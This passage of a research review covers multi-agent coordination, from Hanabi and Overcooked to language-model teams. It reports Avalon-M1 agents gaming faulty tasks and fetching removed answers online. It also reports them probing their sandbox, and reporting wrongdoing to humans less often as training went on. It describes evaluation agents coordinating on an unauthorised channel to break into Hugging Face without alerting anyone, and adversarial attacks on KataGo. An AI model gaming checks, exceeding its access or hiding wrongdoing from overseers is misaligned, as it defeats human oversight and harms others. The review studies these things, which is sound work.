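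- Two agents from separate runs have probably settled on different levers. They match one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average.
- If both had learned to pull the tenth lever, they would earn 0.9 every time.

Ordinary self-play never arrives at the tenth lever, because copies can always agree on a better one. Other-Play changes the training so that they cannot. It gives each agent a partner whose view of the game has random new labels, and the agent maximises its average result over all of them:

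J = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is any relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. Relabelling can swap the nine equal levers, so choosing one of them earns only 1/9 on average. It can't swap the tenth lever with the others because that lever pays a different amount. Choosing the tenth therefore earns 0.9, and the players learn to choose it in training.

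Hu and colleagues then tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 with copies of themselves but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which of their cards were playable also helped, and combining the two methods raised the score to 22.07.

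Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The test was small, and Other-Play has two known limitations. Designers have to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and several strategies may be equally good under the new objective, so separate training runs may still choose different ones. The 2021 paper adds a rule for breaking such ties.

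### Cooking with people

Other-Play assumes that the partner has trained in the same way, which people have not. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how agents work with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. The five kitchens pose different problems, such as narrow corridors or counters that separate the cooks.

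The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them into two groups. They made one model of human play by imitating the games in the first group, and a second model from the other group. They trained some agents by self-play, some in a population and some with the first model, then tested every agent with the second. The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves but far lower with the human model, while the agents trained with a human model did much better with it.

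In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected everyone to move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents had learned to use only one of the two pots, and they stood waiting at it while the person filled the other.

Sixty people then played with the agents. The agents trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out what the self-play agents would do and adjusted, which the human model could not do.

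Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play had done so well against people in Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In their example, an agent that expects a reward of 3 gets 7 when the other player errs. In a cooperative game, a mistake hurts both players, and an agent that counts on its partner for a reward of 8 gets 1. They add that mixed teams of people and agents did well in Dota 2 and capture the flag, but the agents' individual skill may explain those results.

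### Recent methods for new partners

Most methods since then vary the agent's training more, and the main question is what to vary. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on many kitchens, reasoning that an agent that can't rely on one layout will need more general ways of working together. Jha and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that even plain self-play then produced agents that worked well with new human partners.

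Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a limit to this. In their foraging game, two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with many goal positions coped with new positions, but did worse with a partner from another training run. Moving the goals does not determine which one a pair should choose, so each pair still needs a convention.

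One method varies both the partners and the layouts. It first trains a group of self-play agents on many layouts and keeps early, weaker versions of each. A new agent then learns to work with all of them across many layouts. It also has to predict the state of the game one step later, which it cannot do well without some idea of its partner's next move. In a foraging game where both the partner and the positions were new, this agent scored about twice as much as one trained only on varied positions. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens that this agent had never seen. It earned the most and players rated it the most adaptive, even though the older methods had trained separately on those kitchens.

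Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without changing the game. They pick situations at random and subtract a penalty from a partner's reward whenever it comes near one. A partner that has to avoid a particular square must find another way to do the task, so different penalties produce partners with different habits. The program gradually stops blocking situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate. The main agent plays half its games with copies of itself and half with these partners, without any penalty.

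They tested this on a small grid where four agents start in the middle and must each reach a different corner goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and each training run tends to settle on one.

| Game | Training method | Score with own copies | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi | Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Hanabi | Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |
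| Four goals | Self-play | 990 | 77 |
| Four goals | Population of self-play agents | 987 | 236 |
| Four goals | State blocking | 982 | 957 |

Methods with almost the same results in the second-to-last column differ enormously in the last. A team's results with its own copies are therefore almost useless for predicting how it would do with other partners, and nearly all the published results for OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek come from teams of copies. The four-goal game is an extreme case, though, because the goals are interchangeable and nothing in the game favours one way of dividing them over another. In Dota 2, the heroes' different abilities already favour some divisions of roles.

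To test how agents play with strangers, researchers usually pair agents trained with the same program from different random starting points. Real strangers would also have different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters. They wrote 22 variants of Other-Play, with different networks and learning settings, and kept the 11 that played well with themselves. Agents from the same variant scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different variants scored 4.85. The similar scores support the usual test, but the study covers one method in one cooperative game, and all the variants used the same underlying learning algorithm.

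Hide-and-seek agents often lose sight of each other, while the standard Overcooked game shows everything to both cooks. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) trains agents to predict a partner's intention when the partner is out of view. Most experiments also use only two players, although *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes kitchens with three.

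### Opponents trained to beat one agent

An opponent trained to beat a particular agent can cause it more trouble than a new partner. Such an opponent is called an adversarial policy, and the fixed agent it trains against is called the victim. Because the victim no longer learns, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, which makes the task an ordinary single-agent problem. The attacker looks for the policy α that maximises its return J(α, v) against the victim's fixed policy v. AlphaStar's main exploiters trained in a similar way, except that their targets kept training and could learn a defence.

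An attacker can beat a trained agent without being good at the game. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids that had trained by self-play. In a game where the victim had to get past its opponent, the attacker collapsed on the ground in odd positions, and the victim often fell over without being touched. The victim did better when it could not see the attacker, because the attacker was winning by showing it behavior it had never seen in training.

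In the best-known case, Tony Wang and colleagues trained attackers that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, in over 97% of games. The attackers played poorly by ordinary standards but won by leading KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a circle. Human experts then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

Defences have worked only in part. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training on positions from the attack, repeatedly training new attackers and then training the victim against them, and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the circle trick. League training does not remove the problem either, as the fresh exploiter in the 2026 two-player test showed.

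A high win rate against people does not show that an agent can withstand an opponent trained to beat it. People won 42 public games against OpenAI Five by trial and error over four days. A learning attacker could play millions of games against the same frozen agent, but OpenAI has not published such a test. Using copies of one network for all five heroes may also make the team easier to exploit, since a situation that causes one hero to make mistakes is likely to do the same to the other four.

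### Football and pursuit with real robots

Researchers have taken football further from simulation towards physical robots than any other team game. Liu and colleagues trained simulated two-player teams that learned to pass and intercept the ball, although the players had very simple bodies. In 2022, the same group used simulated humanoids, which had to learn to move first. The humanoids imitated recordings of people, then practised football drills, and only then played two against two.

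The move to physical robots reduced each team from two players to one, so passing was no longer possible. In 2024, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported small humanoid robots that played soccer one against one after training in simulation, partly against earlier versions of themselves. The robots walked 181% faster, turned 302% faster and kicked the ball 34% faster than with a hand-written controller. Cameras around the pitch gave each robot the positions of the ball and its opponent.

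Teamwork reappeared in research on four-legged robots. In 2025, Zhi Su and colleagues trained walking, dribbling and kicking separately, then trained a second network to choose among these skills in matches against past opponents. Passing, interception and role changes emerged in training, and the robots later played on real pitches, against other robots and with people, without a central controller. Training the basic skills separately makes the transfer to physical robots easier, but it also means that designers chose the actions from which teamwork could develop.

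Pursuit by drones is closer to a control strategy, since the pursuers have to cut off an opponent's escape. In 2024, Jiayu Chen and colleagues trained a group of drones to catch a faster one among obstacles. They reported a 100% capture rate in unfamiliar simulated settings, then used the policy on real drones without further training. The capture rate applies only to the simulation, and a few successful flights are too few to show how often the real drones would fail.

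All these projects had to deal with differences between the simulator and the physical world, where motors respond late, batteries run down and surfaces vary. The usual remedy is to vary the simulated physics at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation. Berner and colleagues compare this practice to the random changes they made to Dota 2.

Random variation would not make every hide-and-seek strategy work on physical robots. Box surfing would disappear because it relies on a movement rule that no physical robot could follow. Locking has no simple physical counterpart either. In the game, one action fixes a box or ramp so that the other team cannot move it, whereas a real robot would need a brake, a wedge or something heavy, which its opponents might remove. Hiders would have to learn another way to keep a ramp from the seekers, or carry it out of their reach.

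## Language-model teams trained on one reward

Robots and hide-and-seek agents coordinate by observing each other's actions, but language models can also write to one another. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when software lets it run programs, search for information or send messages. A team of these agents can discuss a plan before carrying it out.

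### Why some developers train only the coordinator

Developers built the first language-model teams by prompting existing models to take roles such as programmer or reviewer. They did not train the models as a team, so the networks stayed the same however well or badly the team did.

Training a team of language models on its results brings back the credit assignment problem on a larger scale. One attempt can run to millions of tokens and end in a single score. If one worker misreads a document and lowers that score, a plain team reward also discourages what the careful workers did.

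Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, avoids this problem in its model Kimi K2.5. It trains only the coordinator, which splits up the task and assigns the parts, and freezes the workers. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot did this because training all the agents together is unstable and makes it unclear which agent deserves the credit. Freezing the workers helps with both problems because only the coordinator's decisions can receive credit, and it learns to delegate to workers that do not change. However, the workers never learn to work with each other.

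*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented industrial case of a trained coordinator. Moonshot reports teams of up to 100 workers taking 1,500 coordinated steps. Its training uses a measure called Critical Steps to distinguish real parallel progress from the mere appearance of it, which a coordinator could create by launching workers that add nothing. Moonshot's product material for the next version, K2.6, lists 300 workers and 4,000 steps, but the survey treats those figures as evidence of how people can use the system, not of how Moonshot trained it.

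Researchers have done the same on a small scale. AgentFlow, one of the systems in the survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), has a planner, a tool user, a checker and a writer. Most of them are frozen copies of one small model, and only the planner learns. Other groups train every agent but try to estimate what each contributed, for example by comparing the team's result with how it would have done without that agent.

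Baker and colleagues trained every hider in hide-and-seek on the plain team reward. Avalon-M1, from the company General Reasoning, applies this simple approach to language models.

### How Avalon-M1 trains an organisation

Avalon-M1-Mini has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. For each task, one copy of the model acts as chief executive. It reads the task, plans an organisation and hires up to eight more copies as specialists, each with a role and a job description that the chief has written. The agents share files, a message board with topic channels, private messages and an archive for longer documents. Each agent can also read everything a teammate has read or written, including its reasoning. Agents see new messages only at the start of their next turn.

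The organisation's return is the sum of all rewards that any of its agents earned:

R = Σ over agents Σ over steps of r

There is no critic to say whether this return is good. Instead, 16 organisations attempt the same task, and for most tasks the advantage of organisation i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the 16 returns) / (standard deviation of the 16 returns)

Suppose four of the 16 organisations solve a task and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Every token that any agent wrote in a successful organisation gets +1.73, including tokens from a specialist that spent the whole time on a dead end.

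This can still work because a useless action appears about as often in the better attempts as in the worse ones, so over many attempts the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it cancel out. An action that helps appears more often in the better attempts. The method therefore needs a lot of data. Zarov and colleagues began with 200 groups of 16 per update and ended with 900, or 14,400 organisations. They think even this is too few given the noise, and they doubt that the method alone would be enough for hundreds of agents.

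A shared reward alone does not give a model a reason to use a team, because a single agent that takes all day earns as much as eight that finish the same work by noon. Zarov and colleagues therefore stop each attempt after a fixed time, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and reward the team for what it has achieved by then. Suppose one agent can make 100 software tests pass per hour. Four specialists lose half an hour to planning, and then each manages 80 an hour because of the time spent on messages. With a two-hour limit, the single agent would make 200 tests pass and the team 480.

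| Time limit | One agent | Four specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 tests | 0 |
| 44 minutes | About 73 | About 73 |
| 2 hours | 200 | 480 |

The program also encourages hiring more directly, by giving each organisation a hiring budget and subtracting reward for every place left unfilled. The designers therefore rewarded the decision to hire, as OpenAI rewarded Dota 2 heroes for denying creeps, but they did not reward particular ways of using the specialists.

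The model first imitated 38,374 examples written by another language model, GLM-5.2. It then trained for 200 updates on 147 kinds of task, mostly in software, science, finance and research. One attempt in five used a single agent.

### Gains, and how much of them came from teamwork

After training, the organisation with up to eight hires scored 39.0% on a benchmark of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single copy of the same model. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

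Eight agents also write far more text than one agent, so Zarov and colleagues added two controls. In the first, a single agent had to keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organisation. In the second, eight agents attempted the task separately, and another copy of the model read their work and chose one answer.

| Benchmark (score in %) | One agent | Up to eight hires | One agent with as many tokens | Eight separate agents |
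|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the proofs, giving the single agent more tokens closed 15.0 points of its 15.2-point gap with the organisation. Across the eleven benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent, the extra tokens closed about four fifths of the gap. The eight separate agents scored within a point of the organisation on average. They did better than the organisation at finding obscure facts, where one lucky attempt is enough and easy to recognise, and much worse on professional tasks, where the work has to be divided and then combined.

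Most of the gain thus came from more computation. The organisation added speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the time the single agent needed with the same number of tokens. Zarov and colleagues reconstructed these times by replaying each attempt at fixed reading and writing speeds, so that a busy server would not distort the comparison. More hires did not always help. On proofs, organisations with four hires scored higher than those with eight (45.2% against 39.0%), and on research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with eight hires scored slightly below the single agent.

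Using the same software, two other models did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This suggests Avalon-M1 learned something about working in its organisation, though the other models may simply have found the unfamiliar software hard to use. The most useful comparison would be with the same model trained for the same time only as a single agent, but Zarov and colleagues did not have the computing power for this.

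### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

Early in training, the chief usually split the work by component and hired specialists who all reported directly to it. In the 15 training tasks that involved building software, agents with the title of lead engineer made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 updates and 11% by the end. The share of opening plans that divided the code by component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

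The lead managed less than its title suggests. It made twice as many calls to building tools as other specialists and spent 6.5% of its calls on coordination, against 31% for the rest. The others read the lead's work 15 times as often as they read one another's. With this arrangement, the agents do not all have to talk to one another, and they avoid a problem familiar from human programming teams, in which separately written components do not fit together.

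Organisations also checked their own work more often. The share of attempts with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Another language model counted the reviews, including only those that assessed a teammate's work and gave a verdict. In one mathematical task, a reviewer found a counterexample to a step in a teammate's proof, and the team submitted a different proof, which got full marks. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

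The reward has no term for leads, reviews or help, so these changes fit the definition of an emergent strategy. However, the designers imposed a chief executive, a message board and the habit of hiring, and the model had already been trained on a great deal of text about how companies work. Training made the human job title "lead engineer" more common, much as league training made some human openings in StarCraft II more common than others. The time limit also grew during training, and longer projects may need more organisation, but this cannot be the whole explanation because similar shifts appeared on tasks outside training. For instance, component-based plans fell from 62% to 17% on three software and engineering benchmarks.

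Adding specialists brought diminishing returns, as adding hiders did. Lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, which gives about 3.9 times as much. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and N excludes the chief, which makes the growth look slower than it was. Zarov and colleagues also do not show that leads or reviews caused the higher scores.

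### Shortcuts through the tasks

Avalon-M1's agents searched their tasks for faults as thoroughly as the hide-and-seek agents searched their simulator. Some tasks scored programs mostly on cases where the right answer was an error message. In one of these, a program that always printed an error earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. On a separate task, an organisation asked to write a database server in one programming language submitted a thin wrapper around a server written in another.

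When the developers blocked one shortcut, the agents often found another. After the developers removed the answers to some programming tasks from the files' history, the agents fetched them from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to the task collections during training.

During Avalon-M1's training, some agents tested the limits of the computer system, for example by shutting down the program that ran their commands, which ended their own attempt. The developers found no case of an agent obtaining passwords or other credentials. Testing these limits was the closest the agents came to controlling something outside the task. It is weak evidence about teams, because a single agent trained on the same faulty tasks would have had the same reasons to look for shortcuts.

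### Tests of cooperation outside training

Zarov and colleagues tested whether a shared reward makes agents cooperative in general by putting groups of agents from different stages of training into games not used in training.

In the public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Contributions averaged 49% at update 50, peaked at 81% at update 100, fell to 31% at update 150 and ended a little above 50%. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

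In the stag hunt, eight players each choose between a small, safe reward (the hare) and a larger one (the stag) that they get only if at least six choose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and groups, which played three rounds each, went from succeeding in nearly all rounds to about half. If players had chosen independently, each picking the stag 56% of the time, at least six would have done so in only about 24% of rounds. Their choices must have been linked, probably because groups that failed in the first round grew cautious together. The agents' written reasoning shifted toward the risk that others would not join, but did not become more openly selfish.

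In one game directly relevant to denial, agents on two teams could spend tokens, which served as money, on themselves, their team, a pool for all eight players or harming the other team. During team training, the share spent on harm fell from 56% at update 50 to about 2% by updates 150 to 165, then rose to between 10% and 12%. The agents mostly kept the savings or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1% into the pool for everyone.

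In a fishing game, the agents took almost exactly the sustainable catch at every stage, and the stock never collapsed. The selfish learners of 2017 stripped the apple patches bare, but they had to learn about the danger by overharvesting, whereas the fishing agents were told the sustainable amount.

Avalon-M1's cooperation therefore held up where rules enforced it but became less reliable where it rested on trust. These results come from one training run, and several of the curves fluctuate, so a difference between any two stages is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

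### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

Three more scenarios tested what the agents do when a group could act against human interests. In one, agents could take control away from a human committee. In another, engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report. In the third, other agents urged them to join a simulated cyberattack in order to pass an evaluation. Each scenario ran 30 times at each of ten stages of training.

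| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting to humans, early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a committee | No agent did it | In every run | In 7% of runs at most, from update 100 |
| Falsified safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | By 68% of engineers | 36–38% at the lowest, then 68%, then 53% |
| Simulated cyberattack | No agent joined | In 77% of runs | In 3% of runs at most, from update 150 |

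Refusal remained almost universal. Reporting fell and did not recover in the first and third scenarios. In the second, it fell but then recovered, and the difference between the first and last stages was not statistically significant.

The agents noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97% or more of runs until late in training, and in 70% at the last stage. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents came to deal with everything inside the organisation because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside it. Their experiments do not isolate this cause. Training of any kind might make a model concentrate on its task. They also cite earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when their tasks were more complex. Training a copy of the model alone on the same tasks could help separate these explanations,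 but they did not do this.

The first test was at update 50, a quarter of the way through training, so the results don't cover any earlier changes. In the last three stages of the cyberattack test, the agents that applied the pressure ran on a different version of the model than in earlier stages, although reporting had already collapsed by then.

Silence towards overseers is not a control strategy in the sense used for the games, because there is no evidence that it helped the team or was meant to keep humans from intervening. The silence still gives humans less chance to intervene.

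### Learning to ask everyone

A smaller experiment shows more clearly how rewarding the result changes how a team communicates. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built decision problems from contracts, company accounts, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified the smallest set of facts needed for a correct decision, then divided those facts among several agents. Across eight language models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single model with all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in long documents.

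They then trained the participants together with a coordinator that questions them one at a time and makes the decision. The only reward was another model's score for the final decision. On 36 contract problems, the average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. Before training, the coordinator questioned every participant in 29 of the problems, and afterwards it did so in all 36, usually with short questions.

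No part of the reward was for asking questions, so this change was also unrewarded, though small. The coordinator already questioned everyone in four out of five problems, and skipping someone risks missing a fact because the facts are spread around the team. The team also improved without this change when Park and colleagues trained the participants first and the coordinator afterwards. The score then rose slightly more, to 23.3%, while the share of problems in which the coordinator questioned everyone fell to two thirds.

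The coordinator's habit of questioning everyone carried over to new material better than the benefit did. It questioned everyone on all 26 problems about company mergers, which were not used in training, up from 20 of them before training. The average score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

A second experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker chose the next one or ended the discussion with a decision, and all ran on one shared policy. Training used teams of two or three for financial problems. On 40 financial problems with teams of four, training raised the score from 33.5% to 41.1% and the share of discussions in which everyone spoke from 62.5% to 82.5%. Park and colleagues also paired trained and untrained discussions with trained and untrained decision-makers on a separate set of validation problems, which they used to check the policy during training. Among the validation problems that both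 versions had finished, trained discussions led to scores about 7 points higher than untrained ones, whichever version made the decision. Replacing the untrained decision-maker with the trained one made no clear difference, so the gain on those problems came from the discussion, including who spoke last and decided. On one of the two types of validation problem, trained discussions also brought out a larger share of the necessary facts, by 15.9 percentage points. That share did not clearly increase on the 40 problems with teams of four, and it remains uncertain what raised the score there. Each experiment consists of one training run with a small model.

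### Untrained language models against trained agents

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests how far language models can coordinate without any team training. It uses ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, craft tools, trade and fight. Some tasks need two or three agents to act at once. In others, one agent starts a job that another must finish within a short time. The game sets these requirements anew in each episode, so agents cannot memorise them.

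The researchers put teams of identical language models into the game with its rules explained in text, and compared them with reinforcement learning agents trained in it for a billion steps. They scored ordinary progress and coordinated achievements separately, each as a percentage of the maximum. These are the results at the hardest setting:

| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordinated achievements |
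|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not trained on the game | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4, not trained on the game | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

In ALEM, the best language model matched agents trained for a billion steps, though it had the large advantage of knowing the rules and being able to discuss the task in words. The trained agents scored higher on ordinary progress at the two easier settings, but the language model scored higher on coordination at the medium setting (23.4 against 19.8). By default, each agent in ALEM earns its own rewards and only those that take part in a joint task share the bonus, so the trained agents are not a pure case of training on one reward. Developers have since released stronger language models, so the language-model figures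 are probably out of date.

GPT-5.4 came second among the language models in ordinary progress but close to the bottom in coordination, which shows that playing the game well and coordinating well are separate skills. Communication mattered more for coordination than for ordinary progress. When Tessera and colleagues removed the message channel, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its ordinary progress fell only from 13.8 to 11.6.

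Like agents from separate training runs, different language models coordinated worse together than with copies of themselves. Across six mixed teams, coordination averaged 3.3 points lower, though ordinary progress was 1.1 points higher. Language models share a language, so they don't need a private code like the one that spoiled Hanabi games between separately trained agents. They may still differ in how far ahead they plan and how they expect others to act on a message. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from only six teams in one game.

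### High prices without a shared reward

Agents can also coordinate when each has its own reward. Economists have studied this in markets, because sellers who compete on price would all earn more if none undercut the others.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program earned only its own profit, could see the prices of the previous round and had no way to send messages. Over hundreds of thousands of rounds, the programs learned to charge more than competitive prices. The researchers measured the result by

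Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers behave like a single monopoly. With two sellers, Δ was about 0.85 in the main example.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other lowered its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each seller earns 10 a round at high prices and 6 at low ones, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 16 once. If three rounds of low prices follow, that seller earns 16 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 34 over four rounds, less than the 40 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

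Neither seller is trying to hurt the other in the long run, and the market is not zero-sum between them. Customers lose, and neither program's reward includes their costs. The threat of punishment still limits what the other seller can profitably do, so it is a control strategy, but it works only if both sides have learned it.

Language models can reach high prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices against each other, and these agents also settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how far above. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues gave language models several products to sell, and the models tended to specialise, each coming to dominate some of the products, much like the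 agents that held separate territories in the apple games. Neither study used a team reward, so the behaviour came from the models' general training, the situation and the instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents coordinated in a real computer system. OpenAI was testing them in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July.

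*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

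About 500 agents therefore did not take part. But according to Zarov and colleagues, who based their cyberattack scenario on this incident, none of the agents alerted a human. Some of the agents that stayed out may have refused without reporting, as Avalon-M1 did in simulation, but agents can stay out for many reasons other than refusal.

These findings show that agents can organise at this scale without anyone having set them up as a team, if they find a way to communicate, but they don't show that a team reward taught them to do it. Agents with similar tasks and training could see the same use for a shared board, and one agent's useful message gives others a reason to read and reply. Previous practice in working with other agents could also have helped. The 2026 survey of orchestration treats OpenAI's tools for running several programming agents in parallel as evidence about the company's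 products, and does not claim that OpenAI has publicly described a multi-agent training objective.

Avalon-M1's refusal to join a simulated attack also does not show that team training is safe. It was a much weaker model, and the situation was staged, with other agents openly proposing the attack. The agents in July had a channel that grew out of their own activity. To learn what team training contributed, researchers would need to train one version of a model alone and another in teams, then run both through a closed copy of the July evaluation.

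### Who loses by the coordination

Language models trained on a shared reward have mostly learned to divide labour or communicate better within the team. Findings that involve taking something from others come mainly from groups not shown to have been trained as a team.

| Finding | Trained on one team reward? | Does it deny or control others? |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, reviews and offers of help in Avalon-M1 | Yes | No |
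| Questioning every participant in TeamGym | Yes | No |
| Less spending on harm to another team in Avalon-M1 | Yes | Less than earlier in training |
| Less reporting to humans in Avalon-M1 | Yes | Unclear, since humans lose information but no gain to the team is known |
| High prices kept up by punishment | No, each seller had its own profit | Yes, it restrains rivals and costs customers |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Not shown | Yes, the agents broke into systems they had no right to use |

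This does not make shared rewards harmless. The training tasks that Zarov and colleagues describe do not set organisations against each other, so Avalon-M1 had little occasion to learn to deny resources to rivals. A direct test would have two organisations build software on one limited pool of computers. Each would earn reward for its own results in one version and for its results minus its rival's in the other. If organisations took computers they could not use only in the second version, the cause would be the zero-sum reward, as in the games. If they did so in both, training on a shared reward would have produced denial without a zero-sum reward, which the games did not.
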